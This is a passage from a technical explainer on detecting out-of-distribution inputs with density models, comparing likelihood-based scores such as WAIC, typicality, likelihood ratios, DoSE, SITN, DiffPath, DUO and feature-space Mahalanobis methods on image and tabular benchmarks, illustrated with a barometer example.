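Most of this evidence concerns images, but many filters check rows of measurements. In *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026) tested a flow on 47 tabular datasets and compared its plain log-likelihood with 13 other detectors. The flow had the highest average AUROC, 0.858, and the next best detector had 0.836. The flow ranked ninth or lower on only 6% of the datasets.

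They attribute the difference to two properties of tables. Most of their datasets have fewer than 100 columns, while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. Columns also tend to be less strongly correlated than neighbouring pixels, so a flow has fewer local shortcuts to learn.

The stuck sensor gets the highest possible score, and the gap between it and a working sensor grows with the number of readings. With $d$ independent readings, the stuck sensor scores $d/2$ higher than a working sensor does on average. A working sensor's scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{d/2}$, so the gap is $\sqrt{d/2}$ standard deviations. For 3 readings that is only 1.2, which is close to ordinary scores, but it is 3.9 for 30 readings and 39 for 3,072.

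A low AUROC might only mean that the anomalies are hard to find, so Kim and colleagues count a case as a reversal only if most other detectors beat the flow and even the smallest of their winning margins is substantial. On the "yeast" dataset, the flow's AUROC was below 0.5, but so were those of most of the other detectors. Seven of the 13 beat the flow, but one did so by only 0.0002, so the case didn't count.

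This definition is too lenient, because the flow isn't counted as failing if even one rival beats it by only a tiny margin, no matter how far ahead the others are. The flow's average AUROC and its ranking don't depend on the definition, so they are better evidence that likelihood works well on ordinary tables. A smaller test by Kirichenko and colleagues also supports this. On two physics datasets with 15 and 50 columns, flows trained on one class of event detected the other with AUROCs between 0.71 and 0.88.

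For a weather station, this supports using a density filter on a single row of readings from different instruments. Filtering a long sequence from one barometer is riskier, because successive readings are strongly correlated and a sensor that has stopped responding can produce the smoothest sequence.

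## Scores that correct the raw likelihood

Most attempts to fix the reversal keep the density model but change the score the filter computes from it. They compare the log-likelihood with a reference, such as its usual value on good inputs or the log-likelihood from another model. Some newer ones drop the log-likelihood and use intermediate quantities from the density model's computation instead.

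### Penalising disagreement between models

If the high likelihoods of house numbers are estimation errors, models trained separately might make different errors. Choi and colleagues therefore train five density models on the same data from different random starting points. They score each input with the Watanabe–Akaike information criterion, or WAIC, which is the average log-likelihood minus its variance across the models:

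$$\mathrm{WAIC}(x) = \mathrm{mean}_\theta\left[\log p_\theta(x)\right] - \mathrm{Var}_\theta\left[\log p_\theta(x)\right]$$

For example, five models might give a familiar image log-likelihoods of −98, −99, −100, −101 and −102, and a strange image −70, −80, −90, −100 and −110. The strange image has a higher average (−90 against −100) but also a higher variance (200 against 2). Subtracting the variance from the average gives WAIC scores of −290 for the strange image and −102 for the familiar one, so the filter would reject the strange image.

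WAIC, computed with five Glow models trained on CIFAR-10, raised the AUROC on SVHN from 0.075 for a single model to 1.00, and on CelebA from 0.756 to 0.997. It didn't help with photographs flipped top to bottom, where the AUROC stayed at about 0.50.

Choi and colleagues were puzzled by their result. In a small test, they fitted ensembles of normal distributions to samples from a high-dimensional normal distribution. WAIC was highest at the centre and fell steadily with distance, just as the likelihood does. It should therefore give the stuck barometer a top score too, and by the same reasoning it should have failed on SVHN. They tentatively suggest that the five models varied more in where they placed SVHN and CelebA images in the noise space than in where they placed CIFAR-10 images.

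Later tests were much less favourable. Bomatter and colleagues trained five flow-matching models and got an AUROC of 0.332 on SVHN and 0.450 on CelebA. The variance across their models was about the same for SVHN as for CIFAR-10, so subtracting it did little. They suspect that flow matching gives more stable likelihoods than Glow does.

The type of model can't be the whole reason, however. *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Morningstar, Ham and colleagues, 2020) shares an author with the WAIC paper and also used Glow. Its WAIC result on SVHN was only 0.143, according to the table of earlier results in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model* (Heng, Thiery and Soh, 2024). *DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) lists 0.760, again with Glow. Three tests of the same score, with the same datasets and type of model,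 thus gave results from 0.143 to 1.00.

The choice of units could account for some of this spread, because the same five models could succeed in one unit and fail in another. Nalisnick and colleagues found a gap of 1.075 bits per dimension between SVHN and CIFAR-10, which is about 2,290 in natural logarithms for the whole image. If the models agreed perfectly on CIFAR-10, a standard deviation of 48 on SVHN would cancel the gap, because its variance is about 2,300. In bits per dimension, the same disagreement has a standard deviation of 0.023 and a variance of only 0.0005, which is negligible next to 1.075.

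WAIC also takes a lot of computing time. Bomatter and colleagues needed about 400 hours for the four extra models, compared with about 100 for the main experiments on pairs of datasets.

### Testing whether a score is typical

A typicality test needs only one density model. It rejects inputs whose log-likelihood is unusually high as well as those for which it is unusually low. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* defines the test for a batch of $M$ inputs that all come from the same source:

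$$\hat\epsilon = \left|\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} -\log p(x_m) - H\right|$$

The filter rejects the whole batch if $\hat\epsilon$ is above a threshold. In preliminary experiments, estimating the entropy $H$ as the average of $-\log p(x)$ over the training data worked markedly better than estimating it from samples generated by the model.

The sequence of 30 readings stuck at 1,013 scores 15 above the average for a working barometer, or 3.9 standard deviations. A typicality test that rejects 5% of good sequences rejects any score more than about 7.5 from the average, so it catches the stuck sensor. The test is only slightly more lenient toward low scores, accepting them down to −119.1, compared with −118.5 for a filter that rejects only low scores.

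Detecting smaller faults requires a batch of inputs. If a damped barometer's readings have a standard deviation of 8 millibars instead of 10, its sequences score about 5.4 too high on average, and most of them pass. With ten sequences from the same barometer, the average excess is the same, but the threshold falls to about 2.4, so the test almost always detects the fault. Morningstar and colleagues object that a practical filter has to evaluate inputs one at a time, and that the test gets noticeably worse as the batch shrinks to a single input.

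The test can't detect a source whose inputs all lie within the model's typical set, such as the barometer stuck at 1,003. CelebA's face images are a similar case for a model trained on CIFAR-10. In Bomatter and colleagues' tests, the faces' likelihoods overlapped strongly with those of CIFAR-10 but were less spread out, so the faces were often closer to the average than CIFAR-10 photographs were. The AUROC was 0.421, worse than guessing, compared with 0.790 on SVHN.

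Some good inputs also score badly. In the comparison with SVHN, CIFAR-10 images were so varied that they had both the highest and the lowest likelihoods. The images that the typicality test rated most suspicious were ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs with plain backgrounds.

### Dividing by a second density

A likelihood ratio compares the density model with a second model, called the background model:

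$$r(x) = \log p(x) - \log p_{\text{bg}}(x)$$

Ren and colleagues argued in 2019 that the likelihood depends too much on the background of an image. They proposed a score that compares the image's likelihood under two models, so that anything that makes the image likely under both cancels out. As Morningstar and colleagues describe the method, one of the two, the background model, is trained on images with altered pixels and is heavily regularised, which limits how closely it can fit its data.

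Glow needs about 10,640 bits for an average CIFAR-10 image and 7,340 for a house number. If a background model needed 11,200 and 7,400, Glow would need 560 fewer bits for the CIFAR-10 image but only 60 fewer for the house number, so the likelihood ratio would rank them correctly even though the raw likelihood does not.

By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the likelihood ratio would be the best possible test if the background model gave the true density of the bad inputs. Images with altered pixels are only a guess at those inputs, so the results vary. For models trained on CIFAR-10, Heng and colleagues list Morningstar and colleagues' AUROCs for the method as 0.914 on CelebA but 0.064 on SVHN. Kim and Yoon got 0.851 on SVHN with a likelihood ratio and a different flow. But when they trained the flow on MNIST and tested it on FashionMNIST, replacing the raw likelihood with the ratio reduced the AUROC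 from 0.979 to 0.087.

Serrà and colleagues replace the background model with an ordinary image compressor, which needs no training. If $L(x)$ is the log-likelihood and $c(x)$ the size of the compressed file, both in bits per dimension, the score is

$$S(x) = -L(x) - c(x)$$

with higher values more suspicious. A lossless compressor implicitly assigns a probability of $2^{-b}$ to an image that it stores in $b$ bits, so this is also a likelihood ratio. For example, if PNG needs 5.5 bits per dimension for a photograph and Glow needs 3.5, the score is −2.0. A house number that needs 3.9 and 2.4 bits scores −1.5 and looks more suspicious, as it should.

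The correction is meant to offset the higher likelihood of simple images, but it can overcorrect. Bomatter and colleagues used PNG as the compressor and got an AUROC of 0.782 on SVHN with a model trained on CIFAR-10. With a model trained on CelebA, the correction made SVHN images look even more normal, and the AUROC fell from 0.179 to 0.077. Heng and colleagues applied the correction to a diffusion model and got the opposite pattern, with 0.972 for CelebA against SVHN but 0.080 for SVHN against CIFAR-10, where the raw likelihood had scored 0.990. Equal weights for $L$ and $c$ evidently suit only some combinations of model and data. Bomatter and colleagues add that some kinds of data have no suitable compressor.

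Likelihood regret, which Xiao and colleagues proposed for VAEs in 2020, makes the second model from the input itself. As Bomatter and colleagues explain it, the method takes some extra training steps on the single test input and measures how much its log-likelihood improves:

$$R(x) = \log p_{\theta(x)}(x) - \log p_\theta(x)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the original parameters and $\theta(x)$ for the parameters after the extra training. A large improvement means the original model fitted the input badly.

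The barometer example shows why this can work when the raw likelihood fails. Suppose the extra training refits the bell curve's average and standard deviation to the 30 readings under test. A working barometer's readings already fit the curve, so the log-likelihood improves by only about 1. If the barometer is stuck at 1,003 millibars with a jitter of 0.1 millibars, its readings pass the typicality test, but the refitted curve is 100 times narrower and the log-likelihood improves by about $30 \log 100$, or 138.

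The extra training has to stop early, because a neural network that could fit any single image perfectly would improve its likelihood on familiar images too. The training also has to be repeated for every input, which is a lot of computation for a filter that must finish before the task model runs.

### Several statistics at once

Morningstar and colleagues proposed DoSE, the density of states estimator. In physics, the density of states describes how many configurations of a system share a given value of some quantity, such as energy. DoSE similarly measures how common an input's log-likelihood is among good inputs, rather than how high it is, and does the same for other statistics.

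For a flow, the statistics are the log-likelihood and its two parts, the log-density of the noise point and the correction for stretching. Engineers compute them for every training input and fit a one-dimensional kernel density estimator $q_k$ to each statistic $T_k$. A new input then gets the score

$$S(x) = \sum_k \log q_k\big(T_k(x)\big)$$

and the filter rejects it if the sum is low. Kernels work here, unlike on raw images, because each estimator handles a single number.

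The choice of statistics determines what DoSE can catch. Morningstar and colleagues show that the centre of a 100-dimensional bell curve looks ordinary if one checks only its first coordinate. But the centre's largest coordinate is far smaller than a typical sample's, because 100 independent draws almost always include some large ones. For the barometer, useful statistics would be the average and the spread of the 30 readings. The sequence stuck at 1,003 has an average 5.5 standard deviations below normal and no spread, so DoSE would reject it.

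Morningstar and colleagues tried to identify the best statistic with a mathematical bound, but several did equally well, so they combined them by adding logarithms, which assumes that the statistics are independent. A variant avoids this assumption by giving the statistics to a one-class support vector machine, which learns a single boundary around the good inputs.

Published results for DoSE again disagree, especially on CelebA's face images, where they range from nearly perfect to slightly worse than guessing. For models trained on CIFAR-10, Heng and colleagues list an AUROC of 0.955 on SVHN and 0.995 on CelebA with Glow. Bomatter and colleagues got 0.802 and 0.432 with flow matching, and Javid and colleagues list 0.752 and 0.456 with Glow.

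### Testing the noise behind an image

Bomatter and colleagues' method, Signal in the Noise (SITN), runs a flow-matching model backwards to turn an image into 3,072 numbers, and doesn't use the likelihood. For a familiar image and a perfect model, these numbers should look like independent draws from a standard bell curve. A single image therefore provides a large enough sample for ordinary statistical tests.

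SITN first tests whether the numbers follow a bell curve, regardless of their order. It sorts them into $z_{(1)} \le \dots \le z_{(D)}$ and computes the Anderson–Darling statistic

$$S_{\text{AD}} = -D - \sum_{i=1}^{D}\frac{2i-1}{D}\Big[\ln\Phi\big(z_{(i)}\big) + \ln\big(1-\Phi(z_{(D+1-i)})\big)\Big]$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve below $z$. The statistic grows when the numbers have the wrong average, spread or shape.

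It then tests whether the numbers depend on their neighbours. A Fourier transform splits the list into waves of different frequencies and gives the power of each. For independent numbers, the standard deviation of these powers is about equal to their average, so the ratio

$$S_{\text{CV}} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{power}}}{\mu_{\text{power}}}$$

is close to 1. A repeating pattern concentrates the power in a few frequencies and raises the ratio.

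The two statistics have different scales, so SITN converts each to a quantile, the share of good calibration images with a lower value. The final score is the larger of the two quantiles. An image at the 60th percentile for normality and the 99th for independence scores 0.99, so a clear failure on one test is enough for a high score. Because each good image has two chances to reach 0.99, more than 1% of them do, and the threshold has to allow for this.

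The barometer's one-step flow, $z = (x - 1013)/10$, illustrates both tests. For 30 good readings, the Anderson–Darling statistic averages 1 and exceeds 2.5 about 5% of the time. It is 11.6 for the barometer stuck at 1,013 and 30.4 for the one stuck at 1,003. If a software error sorts 30 good readings from lowest to highest, the Anderson–Darling statistic and the log-likelihood don't change, because the values are the same. But the independence test can detect the error, because the sorted list rises slowly and so has its power concentrated at low frequencies.

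Bomatter and colleagues compared SITN with the other scores on flow-matching models trained on three datasets. The table gives the AUROCs, and the bottom row averages each column.

| Training data | OOD data | Raw likelihood | WAIC | Complexity | Typicality | DoSE | SITN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.105 | 0.332 | 0.782 | 0.790 | 0.802 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.496 | 0.450 | 0.615 | 0.421 | 0.432 | 0.671 |
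| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.745 | 0.729 | 0.954 | 0.984 | 0.986 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.999 | 0.736 | 0.884 | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.996 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.609 | 0.224 | 0.688 | 0.717 | 0.910 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.179 | 0.449 | 0.077 | 0.656 | 0.776 | 0.986 |
| Average | | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.92 |

On average, WAIC and the complexity correction score slightly lower than the raw likelihood, because they improve accuracy on some pairs of datasets but reduce it on others. SITN is best or nearly best on every pair of datasets. It is weakest when the model is trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on faces, where it ranks about a third of the pairs of images in the wrong order.

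The same CIFAR-10 model was also tested on detecting damaged photographs from CIFAR-10-C, a standard test set with 19 kinds of damage, including blur, noise, fog and compression. SITN's average AUROC was 0.85, compared with 0.78 for DoSE, 0.69 for typicality and 0.59 for the raw likelihood. On Gaussian blur, SITN scored 0.75 and the raw likelihood scored 0.20. On JPEG compression, SITN scored 0.97 and the other three scored at most 0.65. SITN's lowest score was 0.60, on reduced contrast. On Gaussian noise it scored 0.91, below the raw likelihood's perfect 1.0.

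Both parts of SITN contribute. The normality test was more sensitive to changes in brightness, and the independence test was more sensitive to motion blur. When Bomatter and colleagues combined the two tests with kernel density estimators, as DoSE does, the AUROC on SVHN fell from 0.946 to 0.915.

SITN still wrongly flags some good images with plain backgrounds. The flow often fails to turn a large area of constant colour into random noise, even in a CIFAR-10 photograph. The area remains visible in the flow's output, so the image fails the normality test. Bomatter and colleagues suspect the design of their neural network is responsible, so another network might not have this problem.

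The tests also cover only some kinds of abnormal noise. If large values clustered together but had random signs, the numbers could follow a bell curve and show no correlation, and SITN would probably miss the pattern. Engineers could add more tests with little extra computation, and SITN already saves time by skipping the divergence calculation that the likelihood needs.

### Scores from diffusion models

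A diffusion model's likelihood can also rank out-of-distribution images above in-distribution ones. Heng and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.091 when they used the likelihood of a model trained on CIFAR-10 to detect SVHN images. Their alternative, DiffPath, measures the path an image follows as the model turns it into noise. At each step $t$, the network's output $\epsilon_t$ gives the image's direction and speed along the path, and the change in $\epsilon_t$ between steps shows how much the path curves.

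DiffPath can use a single diffusion model, trained on CelebA or ImageNet, to compute paths for images from other datasets, because the model turns unfamiliar images into approximate noise too. DiffPath needs the good inputs only after this model is trained, to learn which path speeds and curvatures are normal for them.

The simplest version reduces the curvature to one number, its overall size. It can't distinguish a photograph from its negative, because the two follow mirror-image paths, and its AUROC on that task was 0.500. Heng and colleagues therefore recommend six numbers, the sums of the first, second and third powers of the speed and of the curvature. Odd powers preserve the sign, and the AUROC on negatives rose to 0.994. A Gaussian mixture fitted to these six numbers for the training images then scores new images.

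With the diffusion model trained on CelebA, DiffPath had an average AUROC of 0.931 over 12 pairs of datasets and scored 0.910 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. It needs only 10 runs of the network per image. But in some of those pairs CelebA was the OOD data, so the diffusion model had trained on the dataset that DiffPath was supposed to flag. For CIFAR-10 against CelebA, the AUROC was 0.897 with that model and 0.502 with the ImageNet model, which hadn't trained on either dataset. The ImageNet model's overall average was 0.850.

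#### How resizing can inflate a result

The ImageNet model takes images of 64 by 64 pixels. CIFAR-10 images are smaller and blur when enlarged to that size, while CelebA photographs are larger and stay sharp when reduced. When Heng and colleagues resized the images this way, DiffPath's AUROC for CIFAR-10 against CelebA was 0.999. When they first reduced the CelebA photographs to 32 by 32 pixels and then enlarged both sets, so that both were equally blurred, the AUROC fell to 0.502.

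Nearly all of DiffPath's apparent success on this pair thus came from blur. With the corrected resizing, its average over the 12 pairs fell from 0.942 to 0.850. Bomatter and colleagues avoided the problem by reducing CelebA to 32 by 32 pixels, so their score of 0.671 is more credible than a near-perfect score from a test with unequal resizing. Different image preparation might also explain some of the disagreement over DoSE's results on faces.

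In a working system, the blur would be a warning sign, because it would mean that someone had changed how the system prepares its images. But it doesn't show whether the filter can recognise an unfamiliar subject, so a fair test has to prepare good and bad images the same way.

#### Reconstruction and sensitivity

Another way to use a diffusion model is to add noise to an image, have the model remove it and measure the error. Javid and colleagues show that even a perfect model does not always restore familiar images best, so a small error means only that the image was easy to restore.

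The filter for a coastal station that averages 1,013 millibars and a plateau station that averages 850 illustrates their argument. If noise with a standard deviation of 100 millibars is added to a reading, it is often unclear which station the reading came from, so the best guess of the original value lies between the two averages. The typical error of this guess is about 62 millibars for real readings from either station. It is only about 46 for a reading of 931.5, which neither station reports, because that value is midway between the averages, where the guess tends to fall.

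The model's uncertainty still distinguishes the strange reading of 931.5 from the real ones. Halfway between the stations, a small change in the noisy reading shifts the odds between them and moves the model's guess a lot. On average, the guess is nearly a fifth more sensitive to such changes for 931.5 than for the real readings.

DUO combines both signals. It measures the reconstruction error and also nudges the noisy image in 32 random directions to see how strongly an intermediate layer of the network responds. After expressing both measurements in standard deviations from their average on good images, as $z_R$ and $z_J$, it computes

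$$S(x) = \gamma z_R(x) + (1-\gamma) z_J(x)$$

where a weight $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 sets the balance. Javid and colleagues choose $\gamma$ from good images alone. To choose the layer, they look for the one that best separates good images from rotated and flipped copies of them, so they never need real examples of bad inputs.

DUO averaged 0.897 over 12 pairs of datasets, compared with 0.838 for the next best method, EigenScore. It scored 0.986 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN and 0.872 for CIFAR-10 against CelebA. DUO took 0.28 seconds to score one image on a data-centre graphics processor, compared with 9.48 seconds for EigenScore. DiffPath averaged 0.784 in the same comparison, below the 0.931 that Heng and colleagues reported for it.

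The results are uneven, though. With a model trained on CIFAR-100, DUO detected CelebA faces with an AUROC of only 0.544, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Javid and colleagues tested each pair of datasets with 500 good and 500 bad images, which gives a standard error of about 0.02 for an AUROC near 0.5. DiffPath scored 0.887 on the same pair, but it used a diffusion model trained on CelebA.

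### Adding noise to unfamiliar images

Kim and Yoon return to the likelihood but change the input before computing it. They had found that faint noise makes SVHN images much less likely under a flow trained on CIFAR-10. A filter can't add noise only to images unlike the training data, because identifying those images is its task. Their method, Semantic Proportional Entropy Manipulation (SPEM), therefore adds more noise the less an image looks like the training data.

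To measure the resemblance, SPEM passes each image through a network trained on ImageNet, which turns it into a list of features. It compares this list with the stored features of all the training images and takes the highest cosine similarity $\lambda$, which is 1 when two lists point in exactly the same direction. The flow then scores a noisy copy of the image:

$$x' = x + \epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}\big(0,\ ((1-\lambda)\alpha)^2 I\big)$$

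The main experiments use $\alpha = 0.4$, so the noise has a standard deviation of 0.02 for an image with a similarity of 0.95 and 0.16 for one with a similarity of 0.6.

For a flow trained on CIFAR-10, SPEM raised the AUROC from 0.026 to 0.992 on SVHN and from 0.635 to 0.983 on CelebA. Unlike the likelihood ratio, it didn't worsen detection on the dataset pairs where the raw likelihood already worked.

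But the density model seems to contribute very little to this. When Kim and Yoon gave the flow only the noise, without the image, the AUROC on SVHN was 0.994. The flow gives stronger noise a lower likelihood, and the strength of the noise depends only on $\lambda$, so the likelihood is an indirect measure of $\lambda$. Using $\lambda$ itself as the score, without a flow, gave 0.995.

Kim and Yoon reply that the flow helps when similarity is less informative. To test this, they replaced the real similarities with random numbers that separated good from bad images with an AUROC of only 0.759. For a flow trained on SVHN and tested on CIFAR-10, SPEM raised the AUROC to 0.816. But the flow's raw likelihood scores 0.997 on that pair, so it would have done far better without the random numbers.

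A fairer test used MNIST digits with 15 kinds of damage. SPEM matched or beat similarity alone on damage that changed the images' entropy, while similarity alone was better at detecting geometric changes. The flow can therefore help in some cases, but SPEM's near-perfect results on SVHN and CelebA are evidence for the ImageNet features, not for the corrected likelihood.

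## What to fit the density to: raw inputs or learned features

SPEM's good results came from comparing features, which suggests fitting the density to features directly. The network CLIP, for example, turns an image of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers, into 512 features. A density model fitted to these features has far fewer dimensions to learn, and the features describe what the image shows better than single pixels do. But the filter can't use any information that the network leaves out.

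The barometer illustrates both effects. DoSE detected a stuck barometer from the average and spread of 30 readings, and a density fitted to those two features would reject its readings too. But if a software error sorts the readings from lowest to highest, both features stay the same, so no model of them can detect the error. A density model of the raw readings could detect it by learning that readings don't normally arrive in ascending order.

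Li and colleagues argue that a filter should ideally model only the attributes that separate OOD inputs from good ones. They add that these attributes depend on what the user counts as OOD and may be hard to specify even when the user knows what that is.

### Mahalanobis distance between features

The best-known feature method comes from Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. It takes the features $f(x)$ from the classifier that the filter protects. For each class $c$ it computes the average $\mu_c$ of the training features, and for all classes together a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how the features vary around those averages. The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

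$$d^2(x) = \min_c\, \big(f(x)-\mu_c\big)^\top \Sigma^{-1} \big(f(x)-\mu_c\big)$$

This is the same distance used to tell the broken humidity sensor from the hot, dry afternoon, but measured from several centres. The full method also moves the input slightly towards the nearest class before scoring it, and uses learned weights to combine the distances from several layers of the network.

Without those additions, the score is almost the log-likelihood of a Gaussian mixture. If every class has the same weight and the same covariance, the mixture's log-density at $f(x)$ is

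$$\log p = \text{constant} + \log \sum_{c} e^{-d_c^2/2}$$

where $d_c$ is the distance to class $c$. The nearest class usually dominates the sum. With squared distances of 10 and 30, the second class changes the result by less than 0.0001. The largest possible difference, when all classes are equally far away, is the logarithm of the number of classes, or 2.3 for ten.

*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) traces the assumption that features follow bell curves to linear discriminant analysis, an old classification method. If each class follows a bell curve with the same covariance, the class probabilities have the softmax form that neural classifiers use. As support for the assumption, the survey reports that classifying images by their nearest class centre works about as well as softmax.

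Good classification is weak support for using the density as a filter. The term $f(x)^\top \Sigma^{-1} f(x)$ is the same for every class, so it cancels out of the class probabilities. That term grows as an input moves away from all the classes at once, so good classification doesn't show that the density is right far from the training data, where a filter needs it to be.

### Doing without class labels

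A rainfall forecaster has no classes, so several groups looked for versions that need none. Erdil, Chaitanya and colleagues (2020), in *Task-agnostic Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Kernel Density Estimation*, went back to the kernel density estimator, which Bishop had applied to inputs of only 12 numbers. Each layer of an image network has many channels, and each channel produces a grid of numbers. Erdil and colleagues average each grid into one number and fit a separate one-dimensional estimator to it, using 5,000 training images. This avoids the curse of dimensionality but ignores how the channels vary together. The final score is a weighted sum of the densities $\hat p_{lc}$ over all layers $l$ and channels $c$:

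$$M(x) = \sum_{l}\sum_{c} \alpha_{lc}\, \hat p_{lc}(x)$$

The weights $\alpha_{lc}$ come from a logistic regression trained to separate training images from copies altered to cause the task model to make mistakes. The weighted sum is therefore no longer a density, and the weights are fitted to one kind of bad input, although they also worked for others.

For a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, the method reached an AUROC of 0.984 on TinyImageNet, another collection of small photographs, compared with 0.950 for the Mahalanobis distance. On SVHN it did slightly worse than the Mahalanobis distance, with 0.954 against 0.970. Most of the gain on TinyImageNet came from treating channels separately. With the threshold set to accept 95% of good images, bell curves fitted to whole layers accepted 24% of the TinyImageNet images, while bell curves fitted to single channels accepted 14%. Replacing the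 bell curves with kernels reduced this to 8%, but on SVHN the kernels did worse than the bell curves.

Erdil and colleagues also tested a network that outlines the parts of the brain in scans. When they trained it on scans from the Human Connectome Project, their method detected scans from two other sites, and scans made with a different setting, with AUROCs from 0.90 to 0.97. Bishop's estimator on the raw scans scored between 0.17 and 0.62. Erdil and colleagues attribute its low scores to the number of dimensions, but that can't be the whole reason, because the same estimator scored between 0.76 and 0.93 when the training scans came from one of the other sites. This failure, like the one on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, depended on which dataset was used for training.

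*Task Agnostic and Post-hoc Unseen Distribution Detection* (Dua, Yang and colleagues, 2022) replaces the classes with clusters. Its method, TAPUDD, fits a Gaussian mixture to the task model's features, measures the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest cluster and averages the result over different numbers of clusters, so nobody has to choose a number. Because each cluster has its own covariance, points at the same distance can have different densities under the mixture. A point two standard deviations from the center of a narrow cluster gets the same score as a point two standard deviations from the center of a wide one, although the density is much lower at the point near the wide cluster if the clusters are equally common.

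The researchers tested TAPUDD on X-rays of children's hands, with one network predicting sex and another predicting age, and changed the brightness to imitate other hospitals' equipment. For the age network, TAPUDD's average AUROC was 0.843, compared with 0.778 for an ensemble of ten networks. It detected completely black images perfectly and images at twice the normal brightness with an AUROC of 0.917. At 80% and 120% of normal brightness, it scored 0.49 and 0.58, close to guessing, which matters only if such mild changes also make the network's predictions worse.

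On ImageNet, TAPUDD did well on textures, with an AUROC of 0.976, but scored only about 0.70 on photographs of plants and animals and on photographs of scenes. It averaged 0.763 over the four test sets, while a competing method that uses class labels averaged 0.901. Dua and colleagues reply that textures are further from ImageNet, so a reliable detector should detect them more easily. Part of their evidence is a plot of the network's features, which is circular because TAPUDD measures distance in those same features. Learning that the network represents unfamiliar plants much like familiar objects doesn't help a user who wants to detect those plants.

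#### A flow on activations

Replacing the bell curves with a more flexible density doesn't necessarily help. *DAAIN* (von Baußnern, Otterbach and colleagues, 2021) monitored a network that labels every pixel of a street scene. The network computes far too many internal numbers to model them all, so *DAAIN* fitted a normalising flow to up to 1,784 of them, spread evenly through the network. The flow's likelihood failed to separate good images from bad ones, so the reversal seen with pixels can also occur with features.

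Von Baußnern and colleagues kept the flow but changed the score to measure how unusual each of the flow's output numbers was compared with those for good images. The best versions detected fog and upside-down images with AUROCs of 1.00, frost with 0.85 and colour changes with 0.67. They detected an attack that succeeded on 73% of the pixels with an AUROC of only 0.57. These figures are optimistic because they take the best configuration for each kind of damage. The best single configuration averaged 0.753, and to catch 95% of the bad images it would have flagged 58% of the good ones. The researchers concede that this may rule out real use.

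### Two meanings of "task-agnostic"

Both Erdil and colleagues and Dua and colleagues call their methods task-agnostic, meaning that the methods work for any kind of task, but both methods still use the task model's features. Jang's recommended filter is task-agnostic in a stronger sense, because engineers can build and run it without the task model.

Fitting the density to the task model's features loses much of the advantage of a separate filter. Retraining the network changes its features, so engineers have to refit the density and test the filter again each time, and every other model that uses the same inputs needs its own filter. The filter can still withhold a prediction, but it can't stop an input before the task model runs, because the features exist only once the model has done most of its computation. The only advantage TAPUDD keeps is that it can be fitted without recorded answers.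 The method of Erdil and colleagues loses that too, because it needs the answers to make the altered images that set its weights.

Ramalho and Miranda (2019), in *Density estimation in representation space to predict model uncertainty*, go furthest in this direction. They find an image's ten nearest training images in a classifier's feature space and train a second network to predict, from these neighbours and the classifier's confidence, whether the classifier will make a mistake. On ImageNet classes that the classifier had never seen, the AUROC was 0.846, compared with 0.818 for the classifier's confidence alone. Such a component is useful, but it estimates uncertainty for one particular model.

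The task model's own features are relevant to its predictions. A change in the input that leaves the last layer of features untouched can't alter the answer, so a filter based on those features doesn't need to reject it. But the answer may still be wrong. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The classifier had learned no features that separate dogs from cats, so the two overlapped almost completely in feature space, and the Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537. The classifier that looks only at the first pixel is an extreme case of the same problem.

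### Features from a general pretrained encoder

An encoder is a network that turns inputs into features. Engineers can download encoders trained on huge, general collections of images and use them unchanged. A density fitted to these features doesn't depend on the task model, so the filter is again task-agnostic in the stronger sense. The encoder's training also doesn't push it to discard everything except what separates the task's classes, such as cats and trucks.

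*Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (2025) builds such a filter for driving, without labels or access to the driving model, and finds that these encoders are clearly better at detecting changes in the camera images. One objection is that the features still have hundreds of dimensions. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) therefore says it is unreliable to estimate density directly on features from DINOv2, a popular encoder, and measures the angle between feature vectors instead.

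An unreliable density may be good enough, though. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, fit one bell curve to the features of all the training images, ignoring classes. With $\mu$ as the overall average, the score is

$$S(x) = \big(f(x)-\mu\big)^\top \big(\Sigma + \lambda I\big)^{-1} \big(f(x)-\mu\big)$$

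where the small number $\lambda$ keeps the calculation stable. With the large version of DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, and CIFAR-10 as the good data, the AUROC was 0.983 on SVHN and 1.000 on CelebA. They first reduced all images to 32 by 32 pixels, so unequal blur can't explain the result. CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much like CIFAR-10's but show other things, is a harder test. There the score rose from 0.864 with the small encoder to 0.970 with the large one.

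The encoder mattered more than the density model. Barkley and colleagues also trained a small diffusion model on the same features and used it to measure how sharply the density changes around an input. On a harder test with 200 ImageNet classes, the average AUROC of the bell curve and the diffusion model differed by 0.093 with the small encoder but by only 0.005 with the large one. Neither model was close to perfect on that test, and the bell curve scored 0.865 and 0.908 on the test's two sets of unfamiliar objects.

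#### Encoders with different weaknesses

*Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models for Multi-Encoder Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bhuyan, 2026) compares three encoders by fitting diffusion models to their features and using the log-likelihood as the score. CLIP was trained to match images with captions, DINOv2 was trained on images alone, and ResNet-50 is an older design. The table shows the AUROCs with CIFAR-10 as the good data.

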